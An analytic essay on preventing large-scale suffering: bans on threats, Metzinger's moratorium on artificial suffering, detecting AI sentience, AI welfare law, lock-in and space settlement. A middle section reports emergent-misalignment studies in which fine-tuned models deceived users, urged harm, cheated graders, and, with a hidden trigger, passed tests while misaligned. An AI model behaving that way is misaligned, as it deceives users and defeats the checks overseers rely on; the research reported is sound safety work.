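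The models were already old at publication, and newer ones would probably follow such instructions better. The design is a bigger limitation. A model could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so the experiment does not test whether threats would move to the new target. The agents also cared equally about both goals, so a threatener had no reason to prefer the harmless one.

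### The United Nations ban on threats of force

International law already bans one kind of threat between states. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening a particular use of force is illegal if that use would itself be illegal. So a state does not break this rule by declaring that it is ready to use force lawfully, for instance in proportionate self-defence.

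This approach avoids much of the baseline problem by relying on an existing list of forbidden acts. A stabilizing order could do the same by forbidding people to threaten anything it already forbids them to do. The ban would then not cover threats to do things the order permits. The MIRI draft agreement has no rules about the treatment of animals or digital minds, so under it Alice could lawfully carry out her threat and therefore lawfully make it.

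The court's judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether this held in the hardest case, extreme self-defence with a state's survival at stake. It also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, and the nuclear powers kept their deterrents.

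Article 2(4) also does not cover most of what worries suffering-focused authors. It protects states, and lawyers usually read "force" as armed force. In 1945 the drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic measures. A government that threatened to torture digital minds in its own data centres would not be using armed force against another state, even though the threat might frighten a compassionate rival more than an army would.

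International law also tries to stop states from gaining by threats. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that violated the principles of the UN Charter. A stabilizing order could likewise cancel any concession extracted by threatening to cause suffering. This would amount to refusing such threats on everyone's behalf, but threateners who expected to keep their gains anyway would still make threats, which they might then carry out.

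### Whether a ban could hold

Any enforcer deters violations by threatening to punish them. Under the definitions of coercion that Kiener calls non-moralised, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does, so a ban using such a definition would forbid its own enforcement. Avoiding threats might not solve the problem. Anderson, as Kiener explains his view, holds that one agent coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do. On this view, an enforcer that controlled every advanced chip would be coercing people even if it never threatened anyone.

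A moral definition of coercive threats can exempt legitimate enforcement if someone has the authority to decide what is legitimate. The MIRI draft is suited to such a definition because it lists violations in advance and has a council review any attack. Under deterrence by sabotage, each power decides for itself which rival projects to punish, so the exemption would not cover it and a general ban on coercive threats would end it.

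The order could instead forbid everyone, including the enforcer, from using the creation of suffering as leverage, whatever the demand. The enforcer could still threaten to seize chips or disable a data centre, and rivals could still threaten sabotage, but neither could threaten to burn cities or torment digital minds. None of these authors proposes this rule, though it follows fairly directly from the argument about threats. It would not prohibit ordinary extortion, and it would need a threshold for how much suffering counts, since even economic sanctions can cause hunger.

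Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented value-destroying threats would be stable and agreeable to everyone. They note in *Better Futures* that existing law punishes extortion and blackmail, and that courts recognize when contracts are made under duress. But the threshold for an unlawful threat is high. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. No legal system has yet drawn a line that excludes all value-destroying threats, so they suspect that drawing one objectively is very difficult.

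Agreement is difficult because the ban would benefit some people more than others. People indifferent to suffering would give up a source of leverage and gain little protection, so they might want compensation for signing. But demanding compensation for not threatening to torture anyone would be close to the coercion the ban was meant to stop.

Keeping the ban stable is a separate problem, because punishment comes too late once a threatener has bound itself, as with the two AIs that demand 60%. The threatener might also threaten to create more suffering if the enforcer intervenes. An enforcer designed to care about suffering would be especially vulnerable to this, and would need its own policy on concessions before the first demand.

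Still, groups that are indifferent to suffering may have more reason to sign than they seem to, because almost every group has something it would hate to see happen, and a rule could cover those things too. MacAskill also remarks that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, which may make people more willing to accept a common procedure now than later. Uncertainty could also help a ban on threats, if governments negotiated it before they knew who would be able to threaten whom.

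## What a ban on large-scale suffering would cover

Bans on conflict and coercive threats address two causes of suffering. But many of the s-risks on DiGiovanni's list involve no war or extortion, so a suffering-focused order would probably include a rule about suffering itself. Such a rule could take at least three forms. A creation ban would forbid making new minds that might suffer. A cruelty ban would allow such minds but forbid treating them badly. A ceiling would allow some suffering but forbid raising the total above a fixed amount. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has published a detailed proposal for a creation ban. The cruelty ban and the ceiling are inferences from what suffering-focused writers fear.

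### Five test cases

Taken literally, a creation ban would forbid people to have children, since any child might suffer. Drafters would have to limit it to artificial minds, so it would do nothing about factory farms. Farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onward and about 70 billion in 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites. A cruelty ban is the most natural rule for farms, but it would miss most of the suffering if it exempted standard farming practices, as many animal protection laws do. A ceiling set at today's level would leave the farms as they are.

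A cruelty ban would have more difficulty covering a detailed simulation of evolution. DiGiovanni suggests that a spacefaring civilization might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to predict what other intelligent species would be like before meeting them. If the simulation were detailed enough, the animals in it might feel hunger and injury. Nobody would be tormenting them, so the ban would have to include a duty of care to protect them. Meeting that duty, for instance by removing predators, would spoil the simulation's results.

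A large AI might also divide a task among smaller programs, some of which learn through something like pain. The AI's owner may not know that these subprograms exist, let alone that they suffer. A creation ban formally covers them, but a cruelty ban does so only if it makes owners responsible for whatever happens inside their systems.

Colonists who seeded other planets with wildlife would reproduce the suffering that predation and disease cause on Earth. A creation ban limited to artificial minds would not cover this, nor would a cruelty ban, unless leaving wild animals to suffer counts as cruelty. A ceiling on suffering would cover it, but only if the enforcer applied it before launch, because nobody could remove an ecosystem from a planet many light years away.

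In the future where 1% of an otherwise happy population is miserable, a creation ban would prevent 99 happy digital lives for every miserable one. That is a net loss unless a miserable life is given at least 99 times the weight of a happy one. A ceiling on misery gives odd results whether it limits the share or the number of miserable people. Suppose a civilization of a trillion people has 10 billion in misery, and the order caps the miserable share at 0.5%. The civilization can comply by creating another trillion happy people and doing nothing for the 10 billion. If the order instead caps the number at 10 billion, it permits a world of 10 billion people who are all miserable.

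| Case | Creation ban (artificial minds only) | Cruelty ban | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | Not covered | Covered unless farming is exempt | Depends on the level |
| Simulated evolution | Covered | Covered only with a duty of care | Covered if anyone can count it |
| Sentient subprograms | Covered, but hard to detect | Covered if owners are liable | Covered if anyone can count it |
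| Wildlife on other planets | Not covered | Covered only with a duty of care | Covered, but useless after launch |
| 1% in misery | Prevents the happy 99% too, if digital | Depends on the cause of the misery | Depends on whether it caps a share or a total |

No single rule handles all five cases well. The creation ban is the easiest to state and gives up the most, while the ceiling comes closest to what suffering-focused people care about and is the hardest to measure.

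### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at synthetic phenomenology, or knowingly risks producing it. The term means conscious experience in artificial systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable.
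2. Artificial consciousness could bring such an increase, because conscious machines might one day far outnumber people.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size.

Metzinger calls the feared event an "explosion of negative phenomenology" and thinks one already happened when evolution produced nervous systems. He assumes, without arguing for it at length, that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. This makes the paper suffering-focused, though it is unusual among such work in making a concrete, dated political demand. The date is provisional, because Metzinger also wants governments to fund research on artificial suffering, and the results could end the ban before 2050, extend it or narrow it.

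To start that research, the paper proposes four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a phenomenal self-model, a conscious representation of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. It must be able to have states with negative valence, ones it wants to end. These states must also be transparent, meaning that the system experiences them as real and cannot experience them as representations. For example, a person who knows that a headache is only a signal in the brain still feels the pain. Metzinger does not claim that the four conditions are enough for suffering, but would give moral consideration to any system that met them all, in case they are.

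If engineers could reliably leave out any one necessary condition for suffering, the system could not suffer. Agarwal and Edelman (2020) build on this in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, suggesting that a conscious AI might keep a self-model and go on avoiding damage, but identify with bare awareness instead of with the self that is in trouble. Metzinger offers such designs for discussion as a possible way to avoid suffering, not as something to build now. If such a design worked, an order could replace the ban on artificial consciousness with a much narrower ban on systems that can suffer. But the proposal depends on Metzinger's theory of the self, so an inspector who didn't accept the theory would have no reason to approve the design.

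Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, rejects Metzinger's argument for a moratorium as a category error, saying that Metzinger attributes a property of living creatures to imaginary machines and then demands real action on that basis. Krzanowski reads Metzinger as claiming that every conscious system suffers as humans do, but Metzinger writes that self-conscious beings who don't suffer are easy to conceive of. Krzanowski is right that there is no direct evidence of suffering in any machine. Metzinger could accept this, since the case for the moratorium rests on our ignorance about machine suffering, not on a prediction that it will occur.

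The fourth premise looks weaker to me than anything Krzanowski attacks.

Many activities carry risks that nobody can calculate, and banning them all would forbid nearly everything, so the premise should apply only to risks that are at least minimally plausible. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of the field, treats the moratorium as an application of the precautionary principle, which has the same difficulty. Someone who gives happy lives as much weight as miserable ones would also object that the ban prevents both. They might still accept a short ban, but not a permanent one.

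Metzinger also warns that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may be what first produces it. He relays a concern that Magnus Vinding, another suffering-focused writer, raised with him, that knowing the physical signatures of suffering would help malevolent people create it more efficiently.

The word "knowingly" also creates a loophole. Most AI companies are not trying to build conscious machines, so the moratorium would apply to them only if they knew they risked doing so. A company that studied the question and published its doubts would be more likely to fall under the moratorium than one that refused to study it.

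### Why indifference is enough

Extinction-focused lists leave all of this out because machines can suffer without killing or disempowering anyone. The MIRI draft agreement would delay some digital minds by capping training, but it would let people keep running as many copies of existing models as their hardware allows. Its caps also track capability rather than the potential for suffering, and Metzinger notes that a system of fairly low intelligence could conceivably suffer intensely.

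Gloor argues that a misaligned AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds whenever they were useful to it. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which owners mostly wanted labour and allowed the suffering because they gave the victims little moral weight.

The comparison also applies to an aligned AI, because the slaveholders were human. An AI that faithfully serves people who don't care about digital minds won't care about them either. DiGiovanni thinks an AI with human values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life, so it may even be worse in one respect. How much suffering follows depends partly on how hard it is to build useful minds that don't suffer, which nobody knows yet. Mild concern will be enough to prevent most of the harm if such minds are easy to build, but not if they are expensive.

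Metzinger suspects that suffering could be commercially attractive, because a system that cannot switch off its own distress has a strong motive to learn across many different tasks. Companies that refused to build such systems would then be at a disadvantage, which is a standard reason for a rule that binds everyone.

### Detecting a mind that suffers

No test of consciousness is generally accepted, and the usual evidence is poor for AI. People learn about one another's pain mostly from behaviour and speech. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Its developer can also train it to affirm or deny having feelings, so an inspector can learn almost nothing from what it says about them.

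Metzinger's conditions for suffering don't avoid this problem, because each one concerns conscious experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, stresses that consciousness alone is not sufficient for suffering. An enforcer would therefore only have to verify that one of the other conditions was missing, but that still requires knowing what the system experiences. For example, engineers can check whether a robot's software contains a model of its own body, but they would face the original problem in checking whether the robot consciously experiences that model as itself.

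An enforcer could license only systems similar enough to humans for inspectors to recognize their distress. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and argues that the person's experience could not change without the person noticing. If so, the resulting machine would feel what the human would have felt, and inspectors could monitor it for the functional signs of distress. The rule would admit faithful emulations of human brains but exclude most other advanced AI systems, because nobody can show that a human brain could be turned into one of them through such small replacements.

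Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that developers should adopt "qualiaphobic" networks, whose architecture gives them as little capacity for consciousness as possible. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) promotes the same approach. Inspectors would then check designs rather than feelings. This is much more practical, but it still requires some agreement about which architectures are safe, and rival theories of consciousness imply different answers.

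A ceiling on suffering would require inspectors to count it as well as detect it. Metzinger tentatively proposes counting negative self-model moments, the shortest experiences in which a system finds itself in a state it wants to escape. If such a moment lasts a tenth of a second for a human, a digital mind running 1,000 times faster could have 10,000 of them a second, and a million copies could have 10 billion a second. As Metzinger acknowledges, counting moments without measuring their intensity would treat an itch the same as a burn.

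Inspectors can count chips, but a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is folding proteins or simulating frightened animals. To tell the difference, an enforcer would have to examine the programs, including trade secrets and military work, which would create obvious opportunities for abuse. Small clusters are also a problem. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain's abilities. At that rate, a legal cluster in someone's basement could run about 16 minds of human size, if such minds can be conscious.

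Even a good test of whether an AI system can suffer would make many mistakes. Suppose one system in 1,000 can suffer, and a test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 systems, it would catch 95 of the 100 that can suffer and flag 4,995 that can't. If every flagged system were banned, about 98% of the banned systems would be unable to suffer, and the five that the test missed could still be copied without limit.

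The more weight someone gives to suffering, the more wrongful bans they should accept to avoid permitting a system that suffers. Let h be the suffering caused by wrongly permitting a system, c the happiness lost by wrongly banning one, and w the weight on suffering. Banning is the better choice when the probability that the system can suffer exceeds c/(c + wh). If h is ten times c, this threshold is about 9% when w is 1 and 0.1% when w is 100. At 0.1%, it is hard to think of an advanced AI that would certainly be permitted. The losses from such a broad ban would include medical research, automated labour, and perhaps many happy minds.

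Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, sets four requirements for any policy on AI suffering: it should do good, give clear guidance, be feasible, and fit what we know. Dung argues that approaches that rely on better science tend to fail at least one of these. The moratorium gives clear guidance, but its feasibility is more doubtful because so much of the economy now depends on AI whose inner states nobody understands.

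### AI welfare in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems are conscious. Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that frontier models are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre think current networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30% for the chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. This forecast covers AI systems in general and provides little evidence about suffering, which requires more than experience.

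Laboratory findings have not settled whether AI models can suffer. In April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team described emotion-like representations inside a model that causally affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. *What should AI be to us?* (Ford 2026) describes other work in which language models behaved differently while representing the concept of pain. A novelist's brain presumably also represents pain when the novelist writes about it, so these results are compatible with the models not suffering at all.

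*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings for behaviour consistent with concern for another model's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most. It was the most likely to support a subagent that expressed distress and to build protections into experiments on other models, such as a way to leave an interaction. It also favoured its own model family. These findings are relevant to sentient subprograms because AI systems will increasingly create and manage them, but the study measured only apparent concern.

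AI companies disagree about the moral status of AI. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) and considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, replies in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer and must stay that way. He fears that a model trained to think it may be conscious will act as though it had rights, and that people may then be unable to control it.

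American lawmakers have mostly acted to rule out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. In September a Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

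Some bills go further and would settle by law whether AI systems are sentient. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare them nonsentient, and Missouri's bill would do the same for all purposes of state law. In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of the state measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Rost prefers the British approach to animal sentience, in which a standing committee advises Parliament as the evidence changes.

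The law can deny AI personhood and still ban cruelty to it, as it already does with animals. But if the law declares that AI cannot be sentient, the ban has nobody to protect. A ban on creating sentient AI might attract much wider support. Suleyman, Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose rights for AI, want it to remain unconscious, and Metzinger wants nearly the same thing out of concern for the machines. The public seems sympathetic too. In the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, support among Americans for banning the development of artificial sentience was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Those figures are now old, and agreeing with a survey question requires no commitment.

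### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Apart from cruel human rulers, AI systems are the agents most likely to inflict suffering deliberately on a vast scale. DiGiovanni worries that training might reward spite, or that a model might pick up vengeful habits from human writing. Near misses could also lead to such suffering. OpenAI had a harmless one in 2019, when a bug made a language model maximize the outputs that people rated worst instead of minimizing them.

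The Center on Long-Term Risk now does much of its experimental work on malicious personas. A persona is a character that a language model adopts, with its own apparent traits and aims. The Center studies how malicious personas arise and how they spread from the situations in which a model learned them to others its developers never considered.

Its best-known result is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers at the Center, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The training data contained 6,000 coding examples and nothing about ethics or politics. The models sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked about unrelated subjects. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. In the version that *Nature* published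 in 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

The control experiments help explain the effect. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not responsible. The apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't use the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

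Later experiments produced similar results from milder data. Models trained on over a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks, such as writing poetry to fool a grader, also cheated elsewhere. One of them, GPT-4.1, also wrote about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

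Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to show the bad trait during training, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. But similar prompts can still bring the trait out later. A refined version trains the model on some safe examples with varied ordinary prompts, which reduced this leakage to about the level of a model trained on clean data.

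The experiments support the claim that training can produce a nasty character nobody intended, but that is far from an s-risk. The models only produced text, and they often behaved well. Most of their bad answers expressed a wish for power or gave dangerous advice, which is different from wanting others to suffer for its own sake. To cause astronomical suffering, a malicious persona would have to survive its developer's safety training, remain stable for a long time, gain control of enormous resources and be able to create minds that suffer.

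The experiments show that a ban on deliberately training cruel AI would miss an important case, in which a developer makes a model cruel by accident. Someone who collected unpopular opinions about architecture as training data wouldn't expect to break such a rule, and an inspector would find nothing objectionable in the data. The enforcer would have to test the finished models, and the trigger experiment shows how a cruel model could pass those tests.

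## Why a bad lock-in or a bad expansion can rank above extinction

A cruel AI that slips through its tests does limited harm if people notice and switch it off. Lock-in prevents this, and expansion into space spreads the harm to more places. Suppose 1% of a steady population of 10 billion spend their whole lives in misery. If a life lasts 80 years, that makes 1.25 trillion miserable lives over a million years, about ten times the number of people who have ever lived. If the same society existed on a million planets, the total would be a million times larger. A pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible, but it would add almost nothing to either total. Someone with strongly suffering-focused values may therefore care more about preventing a bad lock-in or a bad expansion than about preventing extinction.

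### How AI could preserve an institution for millions of years

Laws and regimes have so far always decayed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could change this. They make three claims:

1. People could preserve a detailed specification of their values without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them or the values require them to stop.
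3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Writing preserves the words of a law but not how its drafters would have judged cases they never imagined. A stored AI, or a detailed emulation of a human brain, could answer questions about those cases. Digital error correction would repair copying mistakes, and keeping copies in many places would protect against local accidents.

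Faithfulness is harder, because an AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI whenever a difficult decision arose. It could also regularly reset the AIs that do routine work, and put important questions to a vote among AIs with different experiences. A very conservative institution could even forbid philosophical inquiry that might change its members' minds.

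To survive, the institution would also have to withstand disasters and rivals. Most natural disasters that threaten civilization would do so by blocking sunlight for a few years, which an AI civilization with other sources of energy could wait out. The institution's loyal AIs would far outnumber everyone else and could watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or trying to settle uninhabited parts of space.

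The fall of past regimes is weak evidence against a lasting lock-in, since many fell for reasons that may not apply to a future one. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it, and a world government would face no other states. Ending ageing might prolong dictatorships less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

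They are least sure that AIs would stay faithful, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would make this happen. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century could be the most important in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock in*.

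### When the stabilizing order is the lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as people going from being notably uncertain about some important feature of the long-run future to being much less so. Extinction meets this definition, and so would a stabilizing order that worked. Their examples of goals that AI could preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A ban on superintelligence or on torturing digital minds would work in the same way.

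Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how two countries could make a treaty last indefinitely. They would build an AI whose goal was to enforce the treaty, and verify that every military and police AI on both sides obeyed it. They would also keep copies of the original AI and restart one from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted from that goal. Such a treaty would bind even governments that later considered it a mistake.

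An order that begins as temporary could become permanent. Forethought's essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. After ten such steps it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. Its powers could also grow, since enforcing the few minimal moral rules a world first agreed on might lead to much more thorough control.

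### Cruel regimes and contented majorities

A permanent regime that tortured most of its subjects would be an unrecoverable dystopia, which fits Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. According to Forethought's essay, people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths. Someone using Ord's definition and someone with suffering-focused values would both want to prevent such a regime, even if they disagreed about how much worse than extinction it was.

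People who weigh suffering differently may disagree about whether a society that is happy except for a permanent miserable minority is worse than extinction. If 1% of its members are miserable, it ranks below extinction only for someone who gives a miserable life more than 99 times the weight of a happy one. Someone who gives it 10 times the weight would still assign the society 89% of the value of a flawless one. Permanence matters even to that person, because the other 11% could never be recovered.

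Lock-in could make such a minority harder to help. Moral change has often depended on new generations disagreeing with their parents, but Forethought's essay points out that people may soon be able to choose their successors' values. A ruler who designed citizens to be content would not need secret police to suppress dissent. If the miserable minority were digital minds that nobody else considered conscious, there might be no one left to object to their suffering.

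Gloor worries about a related mistake, in which people give a superintelligence a definition of suffering that excludes beings they would have cared about after more thought, such as insect-like digital minds. The superintelligence might then create such beings as animals in simulations of nature or as characters in elaborate games.

Gloor notes that nearly every value system would favour targeted help for the miserable 1%, while only a few would favour preventing the whole society from existing. So the rule with the widest support would forbid anyone to make such an arrangement permanent. No author in this debate has drafted that rule, which would require the order to keep some way for people to discover and correct its mistakes later.

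### Surviving first and choosing later

The option-value argument defends a shorter list of prohibitions on the grounds that people may be able to correct mistakes later. Extinction is irreversible, whereas survivors can always decide later not to expand. Somebody who doubts that the future will be good should therefore keep humanity alive and leave the choice to people who have had time to think carefully. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* makes this argument about space, saying that future generations will understand settlement better and that preventing catastrophe matters more for now. Ord's long reflection has a similar purpose. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for any state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, and treats the long reflection as one possible version.

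Gloor replied that the worst futures are those controlled by agents who would never ask whether to expand. DiGiovanni describes two ways reflective people could lose control: AI might disempower them, or settlers might leave before people had reflected enough and end up too far apart to coordinate.

The reply matters more when reflective people are more likely to stay in charge. Suppose they have a 50% chance, and that expansion would go badly in 5% of the futures they control and 40% of the others. The risk of a bad expansion is then 22.5%. If reflective people always recognize a bad expansion in advance and call it off, the risk falls only to 20%. If they instead have a 90% chance of staying in charge, the risk starts at 8.5%, and calling off bad expansions cuts it to 4%. On these numbers, keeping reflective people in charge reduces the risk far more than letting them call off a bad expansion.

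Option value still matters somewhat, because later generations might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. The reply also gives no reason to make extinction more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, and someone who dislikes the odds can try to improve them.

A stabilizing order might also remove the option before anyone uses it. Protecting the world from dangerous technology could take worldwide surveillance and preventive policing, which might suppress the free debate that a long reflection needs. People who built an aligned superintelligence to keep the peace would have to give it some values, or at least a procedure for choosing them, before the reflection began. If such an AI could do most of the thinking, the reflection might also be short.

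Finnveden and colleagues describe a more gradual path. People could first make society stable in other respects, then spend hundreds of years becoming confident about their values before fixing any of them. They note that this might resemble the long reflection if everybody took part, but a small group in power could do the same on its own.

### Whether a permanent ban on suffering is premature

A permanent ban on large-scale suffering would itself be a lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition. The best argument for making it permanent is that small risks add up over long periods. If an open society has a 0.1% chance each century of falling into a cruel regime that never ends, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100,000 years. A ban that had to be renewed from time to time would eventually lapse. Finnveden and colleagues say more generally that some stability may be necessary to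 keep bad values from being locked in, and they refer to a footnote in *The Precipice* that suggests locking in the minimization of lock-in.

The argument against a permanent ban is that nobody yet knows which systems can suffer. Too narrow a definition would leave some victims unprotected for millions of years, while too broad a definition would prevent vast numbers of happy lives. A provisional ban like Metzinger's avoids making either mistake permanent, but doesn't protect against a series of unlucky events over a long period.

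As a compromise, an order could permanently forbid people to create minds in extreme suffering but let a standing body revise the list of systems the ban covers. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The compromise goes beyond what any of these authors propose. It would also be easy to undermine, because the standing body could remove every system from the list, much as Ohio's bill would exclude all AI by declaring it nonsentient.

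The list would tend to grow if adding a system took only a small majority but removing one took a large majority. People who value happy digital lives would then have good reason to object.

### Settlement as insurance

Space settlement appeals to many people as insurance. Elon Musk, as Nautilus quotes him, sees "a strong humanitarian argument for making life multiplanetary", because a disaster on one planet would then spare people on the others. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a longer-term case in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He cites a traditional estimate that puts the yearly chance of an asteroid impact ending humanity at about one in 100 million. If that is right, the chance of avoiding every such impact for a billion years is about 1 in 22,000.

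The same estimate puts the risk this century at only one in a million, so there is no hurry to insure against asteroids. A colony on Mars might protect humanity from a pandemic on Earth, but it would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there.

Gloor worries about what a civilization that expands to insure itself against extinction would do with the extra room. As far as anyone knows, suffering in the observable universe may exist only on Earth, so it could grow much more than it could shrink. Without expansion there can be no s-risks "by action", Gloor's term for cosmic-scale suffering that people or their successors bring about. But Gloor doubts that a paradise could stay on Earth for millions of years, because keeping it stable might take technology advanced enough to spread it across the galaxies.

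In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik expects that space colonization would probably multiply suffering even if humans controlled it, for example by spreading wild animals. He still advises people who want to reduce suffering to let others pursue colonization in return for stronger safety measures. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, he stresses that no precaution could eliminate the risk of a dystopia. Staying on Earth would not eliminate it either, but a dystopia there would be much smaller.

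### Wars that no authority could police

Phil Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument:

1. Keeping the peace in space requires an authority that can maintain order between settlements.
2. Nobody can build an adequate one.
3. So if people colonize space, they cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

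Torres gives several reasons for the second premise. Isolated settlers would evolve or redesign themselves into different species that might not understand each other. Messages would take too long for common institutions to work. New weapons could be so destructive that deterrence would fail. In one scenario, a colony adopts extreme negative utilitarianism and tries to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Torres concludes that people should judge a policy by its worst case and that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable".

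The political scientist Daniel Deudney worries about wars within the solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he points out that people who can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them towards it, and that independent settlements there would have reason to fear each other. He would give up colonization for the foreseeable future but keep space programmes that serve Earth.

Ćirković's reply to Torres is most persuasive on weapons. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Sun-like stars entirely into energy, and the attack would last tens of millions of years. He also complains that Torres treats all colonization alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, delays he compares to those ancient empires coped with. Only a galaxy-wide civilization would face delays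 of thousands of years. The shorter delays also weaken the case that nobody could police the settlements Deudney has in mind.

Ćirković is less convincing when he says that minds no longer shaped by natural selection would stop being aggressive. The AIs that each demand 60% of a resource go to war without any aggressive instinct, and slow verification makes war more likely. A delay of several centuries could make it very hard to tell whether a neighbour had committed to a demand.

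Danaher mainly replies that people fight over scarce resources and with nearby rivals, so isolated settlements should have less reason to fight. Few people would care what neighbours 200 light years away were doing. Torres's argument, as Danaher sets it out, shows only that such a war is possible. Danaher objects to treating a remote possibility as a reason for extreme caution, because so many everyday activities would fail the same test.

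If defending a star system is far easier than attacking it, neighbours will mostly leave each other alone. This is much more comforting to someone who fears war than to someone who cares about suffering, because a regime that tortures its own population will also be safe from everyone who would like to stop it.

### Why nobody could call an expansion back

Suppose a government launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light and decides ten years later to recall it. A radio message travels only slightly faster than the probe, so it takes 990 years to catch up, by which time the probe is 990 light years away and has already reached any target nearer than that. At half the speed of light, the message would catch it after ten years, ten light years from home. Even then, the recall would work only if the probe obeyed the order.

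Self-replicating probes, often called von Neumann probes, make the problem worse. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates that they could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, for the cost of the first generation alone. If each probe became two, 37 doublings would produce more than 100 billion probes, about one for every star in the Milky Way, so a single launch could be enough. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* likewise predicts that one mission that settled another star system would start a self-sustaining expansion.

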